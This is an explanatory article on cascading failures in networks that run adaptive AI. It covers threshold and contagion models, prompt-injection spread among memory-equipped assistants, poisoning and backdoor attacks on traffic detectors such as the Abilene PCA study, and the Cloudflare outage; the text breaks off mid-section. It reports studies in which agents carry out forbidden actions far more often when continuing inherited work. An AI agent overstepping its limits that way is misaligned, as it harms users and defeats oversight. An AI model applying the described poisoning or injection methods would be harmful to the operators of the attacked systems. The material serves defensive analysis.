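# Cascading failures and security in networks that run adaptive AI systems

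## How failures spread through networks, and what adaptive AI changes

In a cascading failure, the failure of some parts of a network causes others to fail. Cascading failures occur in electricity grids, computer networks and banking systems. On 10 August 1996, one spread through the transmission grid of the western United States. In Italy in 2003, a blackout disabled part of the communication system that operators needed to manage the grid, which made the blackout worse.

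Most of the theory of cascading failures concerns networks whose parts follow fixed rules. Operators now add parts whose behaviour changes while they run, such as filters that retrain on new traffic, assistants that keep notes from earlier conversations, and programs that choose their own next step. A fault or an attack can then spread along paths that aren't on the network plan. The same adaptability can also stop a failure that would otherwise have spread.

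### Basic terms

A network consists of nodes, such as servers or power stations, and links, which carry traffic, power or data between them. A node's degree is its number of links. Cascades include deliberate compromise as well as breakdown. An intruder who takes over one server and uses the passwords on it to take over three more has caused a cascade, often over the same links along which an accidental failure would have spread.

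An adaptive component of a system is one whose behaviour changes during use, through retraining, refreshed data, memory, or its own choice of actions. One example is an agent, a language model that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal.

Parts can also fail together without one causing another to fail. In a common-mode failure, several parts fail at once because they share a model, a service, a credential or a data source. Under the definition of *common mode failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, the parts also fail in the same manner. According to Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) entry, such failures make redundancy less effective than it seems. Suppose two filters each miss one attack in a hundred. If their misses are independent, both miss the same attack one time in 10,000. But if both run the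 same model, they miss the same attacks, so both fail one time in a hundred and the second filter adds no protection. Cutting the link between the filters would not help, because the failure did not spread from one to the other.

In a threat model, security engineers describe what they expect to go wrong. They state what they are protecting, from whom, through which entry points an attack could come, and what they are assuming. The *threat modeling* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies the practice as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence.

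Safeguards never remove all risk, and what remains is called residual risk. NIST lists deliberately accepting a risk as one possible response, alongside avoiding, mitigating, sharing and transferring it. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to operate with a known residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. Under NIST's definition of *acceptable risk*, the residual risk must fall within the risk appetite and tolerance the organisation has set. In US federal systems, an *authorizing official* formally takes responsibility for operating at that level of risk; elsewhere, the decision-maker may be anyone from the owner of one system to a government. Whoever decides needs an estimate of how far one failure can spread, and four simple models show what that estimate depends on.

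### Load that moves

A network has five parallel links, each carrying 20 units of traffic with a capacity of 24. If one link fails and its traffic is split equally among the other four, each must carry 25 units, so all four overload and fail. The 20% spare capacity on each link was too little to survive a single failure. With n equal links, surviving one loss requires spare capacity on each link equal to 1/(n − 1) of its normal load, which is 25% for five links and 10% for eleven.

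In 2002 Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, built the same mechanism into a model of whole networks. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit along the shortest path between them, and a node's load L is the number of shortest paths that run through it. Each node has the capacity

C = (1 + α)L

where L is its load before anything fails and the tolerance α is the spare share (0.2 in the example of the five links). When a node disappears, traffic finds new shortest paths. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails as well, the paths shift again, and so on until no node is overloaded.

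In the simulations, the damage depended on how unevenly the network spread its load. The simulated networks had about 5,000 nodes, including a few hubs with very many links. Removing a random node usually did little, because most nodes carried little load. But when each node had 20% more capacity than it normally needed (α = 0.2), removing just one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even with twice the normal capacity (α = 1), the loss was over 20%. In a network of the same size where every node had exactly three links, neither kind of removal set off a cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity (α = 0.05).

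Motter and Lai also ran the model on a map of the western US grid. The loss of one heavily loaded node more than halved the largest connected part of the network, again with α as high as 1. Removing the nodes with the most links set off no large cascade, so an operator who used the number of connections to decide which stations to protect would have chosen the wrong ones.

### Thresholds

Some nodes fail for lack of support rather than from overload. A server may keep working when one of the services it calls goes down and give up when a third of them do. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gave this a simple rule, which he meant to cover fads and riots as well as infrastructure: a node fails once at least a fraction φ of its k neighbours have failed. One failed neighbour is therefore enough if

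φ ≤ 1/k.

At φ = 0.18, one failed neighbour causes a node to fail if it has five or fewer neighbours, because one in five is 20%. One in six is less than 17%, so a node with six neighbours keeps working after one of them fails.

Watts called a node vulnerable if the failure of one neighbour is enough to make it fail. He argued that a small shock can become a very large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that extends through the whole network. For a random network, his condition is that the sum over all k of k(k − 1) times the share of nodes that are vulnerable and have k links must exceed the mean degree z. Dividing that sum by z gives the average number of further links a failure can spread along after it follows one link, counting zero if the node it reaches does not fail. With φ = 0.18 and a mean degree of 4, this number is 1.73, so failures multiply. With a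 mean degree of 8, it is 0.34, and cascades die out because most nodes have too many working neighbours for one failure to bring them down.

More connections therefore protect a network of this kind, but a network with almost enough connections to be safe can still fail almost completely. Watts ran 1,000 trials near the upper edge of the dangerous range, at a mean degree of 6.14. One shock set off a cascade through practically the whole network, and the others died out. Nothing distinguished that shock from the others beforehand. An operator with a long record of harmless incidents on that network would have had good reason to think it safe.

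### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled two networks, A and B, in which every node depends on exactly one partner in the other network. A node works only while it and its partner each belong to the main connected cluster of their own network. When an initial fault removes some nodes from A, their partners in B fail too. The rest of A breaks into fragments, and the nodes cut off from its main cluster stop working, along with their partners in B. B then fragments in the same way, which causes more failures in A. A follow-up paper with the same title (2010) gives an example in which one power station fails and stops the servers that depend on it. The loss of those servers shuts down more stations, and the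 process continues until the blackout covers more than half the system.

For a single random network with mean degree z, let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial fault. The share S that ends up in the main cluster satisfies

S = p(1 − e^(−zS)),

and this has a solution above zero only if p is greater than 1/z. At a mean degree of 4, a working core remains as long as more than a quarter of the nodes survive. In the coupled pair a node has to sit in a main cluster twice over, once in each network, so the bracket appears twice:

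S = p(1 − e^(−zS))².

The squared term raises the threshold to about 2.46/z, where z is the mean degree. At a mean degree of 4, roughly 61% of the nodes must survive the initial fault, instead of 25%.

The collapse is also far more sudden. Suppose the fault spares 60% of the nodes. A single network settles with 53% working. The coupled pair has 53% working after the first stage, then 43%, 39% and 36%, and the decline continues until practically nothing works. If the fault had spared 65%, the pair would have settled at 46%. Right at the threshold, the working core is still about 31% of the network, and a slightly larger fault removes all of it. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) draws the same contrast between single networks, which degrade continuously, and interdependent ones, which collapse abruptly. In the model, the number of stages grows as the damage approaches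 the threshold, so cascades near the threshold take the longest and leave the most time to intervene.

Hubs have different effects in these models. In Watts's model, wide variation in how many connections nodes have makes networks more resistant to random shocks. In Motter and Lai's model, it makes networks fragile when an attacker picks the target. In Buldyrev and colleagues' coupled networks, it increases the damage even from random faults, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. Advice to add or remove hubs is therefore of little use without knowing which mechanism spreads the failure.

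### Contagion

Contagion needs neither overload nor dependence. It needs contact, and a recipient that accepts what arrives, such as a computer virus or a bad instruction. The reproduction number R is the average number of new cases that one case causes:

R = contacts × chance of passing it on.

If an agent sends the instruction to four others, R is 1.2 when each has a 0.3 chance of accepting it and 0.8 when each has a 0.2 chance.

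At R = 0.8, the first case causes 0.8 further cases on average, those cause 0.64, and the average total is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including the first. At R = 1.2, the series has no finite sum, and growth ends only when there are no new agents to reach or someone intervenes. But if the four contacts accept or refuse independently, about 60% of outbreaks that start from a single case at R = 1.2 die out by chance, so a few bad messages that failed to spread are weak evidence that R is below 1.

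Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent apply this arithmetic to agents in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). They break the number of contacts into a rate (how many other agents an affected agent reaches per unit of time) and a duration (how long it goes on before it corrects itself or someone contains it). They model how failures start separately from how they spread. If each of M decisions has a small independent chance u of going wrong unprompted, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − u)^M. When u is one in 10,000 and M is 10,000, that is 63%. Lowering u makes outbreaks rarer without reducing their size.

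Extra links help contagion spread but hinder threshold failures, in which a node fails once a fraction φ of its neighbours have failed. According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), contagion spreads widely on a random network when the transmission rate is above one over the mean degree, and threshold failures spread widely when φ is below one over the mean degree. At a mean degree of 4, both critical values are 0.25. Each additional neighbour is another possible source of infection, but under a threshold rule a working neighbour also helps keep the node running. Connecting a service to more suppliers may therefore protect it against outages while exposing it to bad instructions.

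### What the simple models leave out

Motter and Lai's model sends all traffic along the shortest path and never restores a failed node, whereas real electric current divides among all the paths open to it and operators restart failed equipment. Watts used random networks because he could solve them mathematically, and said that they are not very realistic. He also lacked good data on the sizes of real cascades, so he could not say which real systems are near the boundary where large cascades become possible. Buldyrev and colleagues give every node exactly one partner in the other network and no backup power. Their sharp threshold is exact only for infinitely large networks. In finite networks, there is a range of damage over which the same amount sometimes brings down both networks and sometimes does not.

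Averages also hide how unevenly infections spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports simulations in which assistants with memory work for separate users, who send each other files. In the larger simulations, with 30 assistants each, early cases caused between 1.3 and 2.1 new infections each on average. This average, R, then fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Yet 53% of the infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The paper also reports smaller workflows in which two steps of transmission were measured separately. When an uninfected assistant opened a file, the file carried the malicious content in 18% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. Once an assistant had opened such a file, it took up the content in 69% to 100% of cases. For those models, keeping malicious files out of circulation had more potential to reduce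 transmission than relying on assistants to resist the content.

Wu and colleagues warn that R is a property of a whole deployment and can't be measured by testing one agent with one message, because repeated contacts, limited capacity and shared causes of failure all shift the threshold. Real incidents can also combine the mechanisms, as when an overloaded power station fails and causes its control computers to fail too.

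For networks that run AI, the most serious omission is that α, φ, p and R all stay constant once the cascade begins.

### What adaptation does to the quantities

Retraining and refreshed data change how a component responds to a given input, which changes the threshold φ and the chance of acceptance. In the random network of mean degree 4 with φ = 0.18, failures multiply by 1.73. If engineers retrain its components to tolerate missing inputs, raising φ to 0.25, the multiplier falls to 0.95 and large cascades stop. Similarly, training that lowers agents' acceptance of bad instructions from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces R from 1.2 to 0.8. Bad training data can lower φ or raise acceptance. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) also point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a model trained further on new data may stop giving the same predictions for old data.

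One trained model or data file often serves many nodes, so a change to it can alter them all on the same day. If the change is faulty, it lowers p, the share of nodes that survive the initial fault. An update that disables 40% of the nodes leaves p = 0.6, which is low enough for the coupled networks of mean degree 4 to collapse. If the operator releases the same update to 5% of the nodes first and stops there, p is 0.95 and about 90% of the pair keeps working. This precaution, called a staged rollout, limits the size of the initial fault but doesn't improve the update itself.

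Memory and context can change what a model does from one hour to the next without retraining. This affects both the chance of acceptance and how long an affected agent stays affected. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 simulated jobs, such as releasing software or handling medical messages. On normal versions of the tasks, the four main models carried out the forbidden action in 0 to 5% of cases. When the agents instead inherited half-finished work that was already heading for the forbidden action, and were told to continue, they carried it out in 40 to 95% of cases. These percentages are rough, because they come from single runs of each job and a modified model wrote the unfinished work. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the chance of acceptance in a clean test may be a poor guide to the chance in the middle of a job.

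Stored material also prolongs exposure. In one run from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the run's 30 infections. Even after an assistant's memory was cleared, the next infected file it read could infect it again.

Context can also help, by letting an agent notice its mistakes sooner. An agent that notices a mistake in half the time makes half as many harmful contacts, and R falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Shared memory is harder to judge. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) recommends it so that agents working together start from the same facts and behave consistently. That is sensible, but a single shared data source can also mislead all of them at once, causing a common-mode failure.

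A component that chooses its own actions can alter the network itself by changing where load goes, which links exist, or how many contacts an agent makes. In the earlier example of five links with capacity 24, a controller that drops 4 units of low-priority traffic after the first failure leaves 96 units for the other four links, which can just carry 24 each. But a controller that has learned to use up spare capacity might fill the links to 22 units each. This lowers the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.09 before any link fails, and one failure then leaves 27.5 units for each surviving link, which is more than it can carry. Agents that choose their own contacts can also change R. If each contact has a 0.2 chance of acceptance, going from four contacts to seven raises R from 0.8 to 1.4. When many controllers learn to respond to the same signal, they may also move load together. Darius and colleagues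 describe such herding among AI traders in an imagined electricity market.

Dependence can be changed too. A network whose operators repair it with an AI service that runs over the same network has the kind of coupling that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled, perhaps without anyone having chosen it. A fallback that lets nodes run alone for a while removes the coupling, and if every node has one, the share of nodes that must survive falls from 61% back towards 25%. Xing and Lin propose related measures as directions for research, including redundancy that increases when conditions look risky, simpler policies for agents under stress, and automatic return to the last safe state, but they report no tests of them. Extra redundancy also uses computing power and energy, so a system that adjusts its own redundancy will have the same incentive to reduce its safety margin as the controller that filled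 the links.

### Assumptions that adaptation weakens

A threat model for ordinary software usually takes four things for granted:

- components behave tomorrow as they did in testing
- data stays separate from instructions
- the designers know the connections
- events move slowly enough for people to respond

None of these assumptions was ever strictly true. Software changes with every update, and attackers have long disguised commands as data, but adaptive components make such exceptions routine.

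Permissions work on a phone because an app's behaviour is stable. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and requests the permissions those tasks need, and the user agrees to them at installation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, contrasts this with an AI agent, whose user states a task in ordinary language and may change it during the conversation. The right permissions change with the task, and a person or a system must infer them from loosely worded requests. A security review at launch covers only the tasks the reviewers thought of.

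Engineers took decades to build the separation of data from instructions into conventional systems. Processors can mark regions of memory as data that they must not execute, and databases can receive a query separately from the user's values, so that a value cannot become a command. A language model receives everything in one stream of tokens, the small units of text that it processes. This allows prompt injection, in which text in an agent's input acts as an instruction that the user did not give. Agents also need to take new instructions from sources such as tool descriptions while they work, so a ban on all instructions that don't come from the user would make them useless.

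*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. This is unproven, but the defences tried so far have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapted to them. The paper proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules outside it. The chance that an agent accepts a malicious instruction may never reach zero, so limiting what the agent can reach afterwards is a surer way to reduce contagion. One way to do this is segmentation, which divides the network into parts and controls the traffic between them.

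Wu and colleagues looked for unplanned connections in 14 set-ups from public software for evaluating agents, where each run is supposed to be separate from the others. In one set-up, the software started two containers (isolated environments on the same machine) on a shared default network, and a test program in one container read fresh data from the other. The same attempt failed in a different set-up, where each project had its own network. The difference was a configuration setting, so the hole is easy to close once somebody has found it. The researchers supplied the other container's address themselves, so they showed that a path existed, but not that an agent would discover it. The simulated assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had no network path to one another. People connected them by sending files to colleagues, a link that no network diagram would show.

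The longer an operator takes to stop an affected agent, the higher R, the average number of other agents it affects. Suppose an affected agent reaches four others per hour, each with a 0.2 chance of accepting a bad instruction. If an operator stops it after one hour, R is 0.8. If the operator takes two hours, R is 1.6 and the instruction can spread through the network. If the agent reaches forty others per hour, the operator has seven and a half minutes to stop it before R passes 1. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses a related model in which a cleaned agent can catch the same infection again. Above the threshold in that model, the infection persists at a steady level, and slower clean-up raises that level.

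An automatic response can meet a deadline of seven and a half minutes, which a person on call will rarely do. But a program allowed to isolate nodes anywhere in the network is one more shared component. If it learns from the traffic it monitors, an attacker who controls some of that traffic can influence it.

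## A traffic detector that learned from its attacker

Data poisoning means placing data where a learning system will train on it, in order to change what the system does. Network defences that learn from traffic are exposed to it because attackers can send some of that traffic. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a detector of this kind using traffic recorded in 2004 on Abilene, a backbone network that linked American universities. The recordings are more than twenty years old, but the detector's mathematics is simple enough for a reader to follow the poisoning from start to finish.

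### How the detector found unusual traffic

Abilene had 12 sites joined by 15 links. Traffic could enter at any site and leave at any site, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 flows. An operator watching for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic, would like to measure each flow separately, but could readily observe only the total on each link. Each total combines many flows, so a flood in one of them can go unnoticed.

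The detector Lakhina and colleagues proposed in 2004 used principal component analysis (PCA) to get around this. It treated the traffic volumes on all links in a five-minute interval as one point, with one dimension per link. PCA finds the direction, or component, in which these points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Abilene's data had 54 dimensions, counting each direction of a link and the traffic entering and leaving each site. Four components captured most of the variance because a few flows dominated the traffic. The survey *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2014) attributes the method's success to this concentration.

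The detector took variation along those four directions as normal. For each new interval it subtracted the average traffic, removed the part that lay along the four directions, and raised an alarm if the remainder r was too large:

‖r‖² > Q

where Q is a threshold calculated from the training data.

Normal traffic drifts as customers and routes change, so a detector trained once goes out of date. The study assumed weekly retraining, as earlier work had. Each week's detector learned from the previous week's traffic, excluding any intervals the old detector had flagged.

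### What the added traffic changed

The attacker in the study wants to send a flood of traffic from one site to another and controls some customers, or a router, at the site where the flood enters the network. Before the flood, the attacker sends harmless extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The attacker can't delay or delete other people's traffic or falsify the volumes that routers report.

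A network of two links shows why this works. Suppose their traffic always rises and falls by the same amount, so that all the variation lies along a diagonal line, and the detector raises an alarm for traffic more than 5 units from that line. An attack that adds 10 units to the first link alone lands 7.1 units away, so the detector catches it. But suppose the attacker spends the training week adding traffic to the first link that varies independently of the normal traffic, with twice the variance of that link's normal traffic. The direction of greatest variance swings halfway from the diagonal towards the first link's axis. The same attack then lands only 3.8 units from the new line and passes. Recalculating the threshold from the poisoned week would raise it, which helps the attacker further.

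Because the effect depends on variance, adding chaff is most effective when traffic is already high. In the study's main strategy, the attacker added (y − α)^θ of chaff in each interval, where y is the current volume on the link at the entry site, α is usually its average, and θ sets the strength. When y was below α, the attacker added nothing. The attacker needs to observe only that one link.

### Poisoning in one week

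Rubinstein and colleagues trained the detector on one week of traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next. They simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each of the test week's 2,016 intervals. They chose the weeks on which the unpoisoned detector did best, and on those weeks it missed 3.67% of the floods.

Chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased the share of floods that the detector missed to 28%. With the same increase in traffic, an attacker who could see every link, knew the future traffic and could add chaff anywhere raised that share to 38%. No real attacker has those powers, and the researchers included the case to find the limits of the method. Even with a 28% chance of success, an attacker whose flood fails can try again five minutes later, though each failure raises an alarm.

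Changing the alarm threshold did not help, because with 20% chaff the detector did little better than random guessing at any setting. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already found, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, that letting PCA use more components did not help either.

### Poisoning over several weeks

A cruder detector shows what an attacker gains by waiting. Suppose an alarm sounds at 1.5 times the learned baseline, and retraining sets the baseline to the latest week's average. Traffic starts at 100 units, so the alarm level is 150. An attacker adds enough traffic to raise the average by 5% a week. After n weeks the alarm level is

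150 × 1.05ⁿ

which comes to 191 after five weeks and 201 after six. Traffic at twice the original level now passes. The average never came close to setting off the alarm on the way: in the sixth week it was 134, against an alarm level of 191.

Rubinstein and colleagues tried the same approach on the PCA detector. When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the share of attacks the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 50% in three weeks. With growth of 15% a week, the share passed 70%. To reach 50% in a single week, the attacker had to increase traffic by about 18%. Three weekly rises of 5% compound to nearly 16%, so the gradual attack needs only slightly less added traffic. Its advantage is that traffic changes little from one week to the next.

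Discarding flagged intervals before retraining gave little protection. At growth rates of 5% or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff. At 15%, it rejected much more at first, but the chaff it accepted distorted it so much that after a month its rejection rate had fallen to about 5% too.

The multi-week figures come from simulated traffic, with daily and weekly patterns modelled on Abilene's but no long-term drift. On the real recordings, the detector often performed badly from one week to the next even without an attacker. The researchers argue that steady traffic is the easiest case for PCA. A failure there is therefore strong evidence of a weakness, but a poor guide to how many weeks an attack would take on a live network. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had already found in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* that the detector was hard to tune on Abilene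 and on a second backbone. They also found that routing outages in the training data can distort what it treats as normal, so an accident can have some of the same effects as deliberate poisoning.

### The robust version

PCA is easy to poison because it relies on variance, which squares every deviation and so gives a few extreme points great influence. Traffic volumes of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a standard deviation of 1.6. If the 14 becomes 100, the standard deviation rises to 40. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, is 1 in both cases. An attacker has to control half of the data to move the median absolute deviation at will.

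The researchers' replacement detector, also named ANTIDOTE, looks for the directions in which this median measure is greatest. It also uses medians to find the centre of the data and set the alarm threshold. Nelson (2010), one of the researchers, reports in the thesis *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that the new detector missed about half as many floods as the original at any given level of chaff. Without poisoning, it was almost as accurate as the original.

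It did better still against slow poisoning. With traffic growing 2% a week, it missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while the original missed more than 50%. At 5% and 15% a week, the share it missed peaked within a few weeks and then fell, because it rejected more of the chaff as the chaff grew. In the original detector, each week's chaff made the next week's easier to accept.

Halving the 28% rate still leaves it at nearly four times the unpoisoned rate. Nobody had yet designed an attack against ANTIDOTE itself. The all-seeing attacker's strategy, which was tuned to defeat PCA, was the least effective of the three against ANTIDOTE, so a strategy tuned to ANTIDOTE might do considerably better. Nelson left the worst case as an open question.

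### Poisoning in newer detectors

Many detectors are neural networks, and engineers can update them in several ways. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists periodic retraining from scratch, small adjustments to an existing network, and continual learning, which adds new tasks while trying to preserve old ones. When human labels are scarce, some systems also label new traffic themselves, so they may train on their own mistakes.

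Continual learning often relies on a replay buffer, a store of past examples that the detector trains on again at each update so that it does not forget them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that one corrupted entry in the buffer can affect every later update. On Abilene, the attacker had to add more chaff each week, and a buffer would remove that work. But the attacks studied in the paper include changing the labels on stored examples, which requires write access to the buffer, a much stronger assumption than being able to send traffic.

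In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000. A detector with a backdoor misclassifies traffic that has certain trigger features but works almost normally otherwise, so testing it on ordinary traffic would reveal little wrong. The researchers, most of them at the defence company Thales, propose looking for features that trigger odd behaviour and comparing the suspect model with a simpler baseline model derived from it.

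Other results favour the defender. Kravchik (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, attacked a detector for industrial control systems that trained continuously on physical measurements. The attack algorithms could poison the detector, but only for a small set of attack types and sizes. On a widely used dataset from a water treatment plant built for research, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* examines a simpler detector, which measures how far new data lies from the average of past data. Poisoning works when the attacker faces no constraints, but limits on the attacker can make it arbitrarily difficult. These include a limit on the share of traffic the attacker controls and a cap on false alarms, since poisoning that makes a detector reject too much innocent traffic is likely to draw attention.

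Doubts about realism are common in this literature because detectors usually see summary features of a connection, such as its duration and number of packets, and researchers can alter those numbers in ways that no real connection could reproduce. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, addresses this by separating two kinds of test. The models classify a new record by comparing it with labelled examples, so an attacker can influence them through the choice of examples, without retraining. Nassiri's poisoning tests do this with genuine, unmodified traffic records. The evasion tests, which disguise the attack itself, change the features freely, so Nassiri treats them as evidence of weakness in the model rather than as traffic that someone could send.

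*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) is more sceptical about evasion. Many laboratory attacks use the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input, and an outsider doesn't have those. The paper cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade a detector. This doesn't settle whether poisoning is a realistic threat, since the Abilene attacker needed to know only the traffic volume on one link. *Online AutoML* (2026) says that few studies have examined poisoning of detection systems that learn continuously from live traffic.

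A little evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Nelson's thesis reproduces emails that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010. The emails are full of rare words, contain no advertisement, and closely resemble messages designed to poison a spam filter's training data. There were too few of them to affect a large commercial filter, and their purpose is uncertain.

### The training data as an entry point

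For a detector with fixed rules, engineers need to consider whether hostile traffic can get past it. Once they retrain the detector on live traffic, the same packets cross the trust boundary twice, first as input to classify and later as training data that changes how the detector classifies. Prompt injection blurs a similar line between data and instructions. An attacker with no access to the detector may still influence it by sending traffic that it will learn from. The threat model therefore has to cover who can influence the training data, over how many updates, and who can write to the stores that hold it.

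Poisoning can also make a defence harm the network it protects. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on Autograph, a system that learned to block computer worms. The attacker first scans the network so that Autograph flags the attacker's machine as infected. The machine then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests for some resource, and Autograph learns a rule that blocks the real requests too, which looks like an outage to users.

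If many sites share one trained model, poisoning it can cause a common-mode failure. Sharing the training gives attackers more ways to interfere. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes a detector that combines models from many computers. One computer can shift the thresholds for every category of anomaly by adding records of rare but unrelated events to its own model. F-Secure proposes discarding suspicious contributions or trimming extreme ones before combining them, which resembles ANTIDOTE's use of medians.

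A staged rollout protects against updates that visibly break something, such as the faulty data file for Cloudflare's bot detector in November 2025. It would do much less against a backdoor like Spelter and colleagues', because performance would look normal at the first 5% of sites and the operator would extend the update to the rest.

### The cost of never updating

Freezing the detector closes this entry point. With the baseline fixed at 100, the alarm threshold stays at 150, so traffic would set it off before reaching 200, however slowly the attacker increases it. But a frozen detector also raises alarms about ordinary use if the network becomes more popular. If legitimate traffic grows by 5% a week, it averages 155 after nine weeks. No detector can tell this growth from the attacker's by volume alone.

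*Protecting a Moving Target* describes how detectors that guard websites raise false alarms whenever developers change the site. A security officer then has to spend time investigating and checking with the developers that the change was legitimate. The paper's remedy is to detect such changes automatically and retrain only the models they affect.

Another compromise is to screen the training data. Nelson tested a screen for the spam filter SpamBayes that rejects any training message that makes a trial copy of the filter less accurate. Without the screen, an attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make the filter misclassify 19% of legitimate mail with a realistic word list, and over 95% with an idealised one. The screen caught every message from these attacks, but it was much less effective against poisoned messages aimed at a single future email. When there was no attack,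 it reduced the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly from 98% to 95%. Nelson also warns that the screen may reject new kinds of spam because they differ from the old, which would slow the learning that was the reason for retraining.

An operator can also limit how far each update moves the detector. If the baseline in the earlier example can rise by at most 1% a week, an attacker needs 29 weeks instead of six to get doubled traffic past the detector. Legitimate growth faster than 1% a week will eventually cause false alarms, and someone then has to decide whether to raise the baseline by hand. That person needs evidence other than traffic volume, such as a list of new customers, because an attacker may have generated the extra traffic.

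## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare, a company whose servers sit between websites and their visitors, updates its detector of automated visitors every five minutes, whereas the Abilene detector retrained once a week. On 18 November 2025, one of Cloudflare's updates disrupted much of the traffic through its network for about three hours because the update was too large for the software that had to load it. Nobody had poisoned the detector or attacked the network. Cloudflare estimates that roughly 20% of websites use its services (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025).

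### How the file grew

The detector, Bot Management, gives each request a score that indicates whether a program or a person sent it. Cloudflare's customers use the scores in their own rules, for example to block bots. In 2023 Cloudflare reported that its machine-learning model gave the final score for over 72% of requests, on a network that handled an average of 46 million requests per second.

The model bases its scores on features, which are individual traits of a request. A configuration file lists these features. A database query produces a new version of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine on the network so that the detector can keep up with new kinds of bot.

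Cloudflare (2025) published its account of the outage the same day. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. Until then, a user who asked for a list of columns saw only those from tables in one database, called default. After the change, the list also included columns from the underlying tables in a second database, r0, which users could already reach indirectly. The change was part of an effort to improve security and reliability by applying limits and access rights to individual users instead of one shared account.

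The query that built the feature file listed the columns of a table without specifying a database. It now returned columns from both databases, so the file contained many duplicates.

Every request to Cloudflare passes through a program called the core proxy, which runs Bot Management as one of its modules. To save time, the module reserved memory in advance for 200 features, and the model used about 60. When a file with more than 200 features arrived, the size check returned an error that the code did not handle, so the program crashed and visitors saw an error page.

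Cloudflare's figures are not quite consistent. It reports that the file doubled in size, but doubling the 60 features the model used would give only 120, well under the limit. Either the number of rows more than tripled, or the file already listed more features than the model used.

When the outage happened, Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy to a new one. The new version returned errors. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, which made people look like bots. Sites on the old version that used the scores to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors, while those that didn't use the scores were unaffected.

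Requests on the new proxy failed before they received a score, while scores of zero appeared on the old proxy because the software could not generate scores properly. Neither problem came from what the model had learned or how it classified traffic.

### Why the fault was hard to find

Visitors to customers' sites began to see errors at 11:28. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers started to investigate a minute later. They became confident that the feature file was the cause only at 13:37.

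One reason was that the network kept recovering. Engineers were updating the database cluster one part at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network failed or recovered depending on whether the latest file was bad or good. The monitoring company ThousandEyes observed this from outside. Its *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) describes how the same test of the same service might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Once the whole cluster had been updated, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

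Cloudflare released the database change gradually, which is a usual precaution, but this gave little protection because even the first updated part of the cluster could produce a file for the whole network. A staged rollout limits the blast radius (the set of systems and people that one fault can reach) only if the first stage serves a small share of the users.

Internal faults rarely come and go like this, so staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large denial-of-service attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. Then, by coincidence, Cloudflare's status page went down as well. That page runs entirely outside Cloudflare's infrastructure, so some of the team thought an attacker might be targeting both.

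The first visible symptom was also misleading. Workers KV, a data store that many other Cloudflare products use, was slow and returning errors. Engineers spent the first hour and a half trying to repair it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, but it was failing only because its requests went through the broken proxy.

### What failed next

Access, which companies use to control who can log in to their internal applications, also depended on the proxy, and most new logins failed. Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, failed too. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard used Turnstile, so customers who weren't already logged in could not reach the settings they needed to work around the outage. The diagnostic tools attached extra information to each error, and there were so many errors that this used enough processing power to slow the responses that still got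 through.

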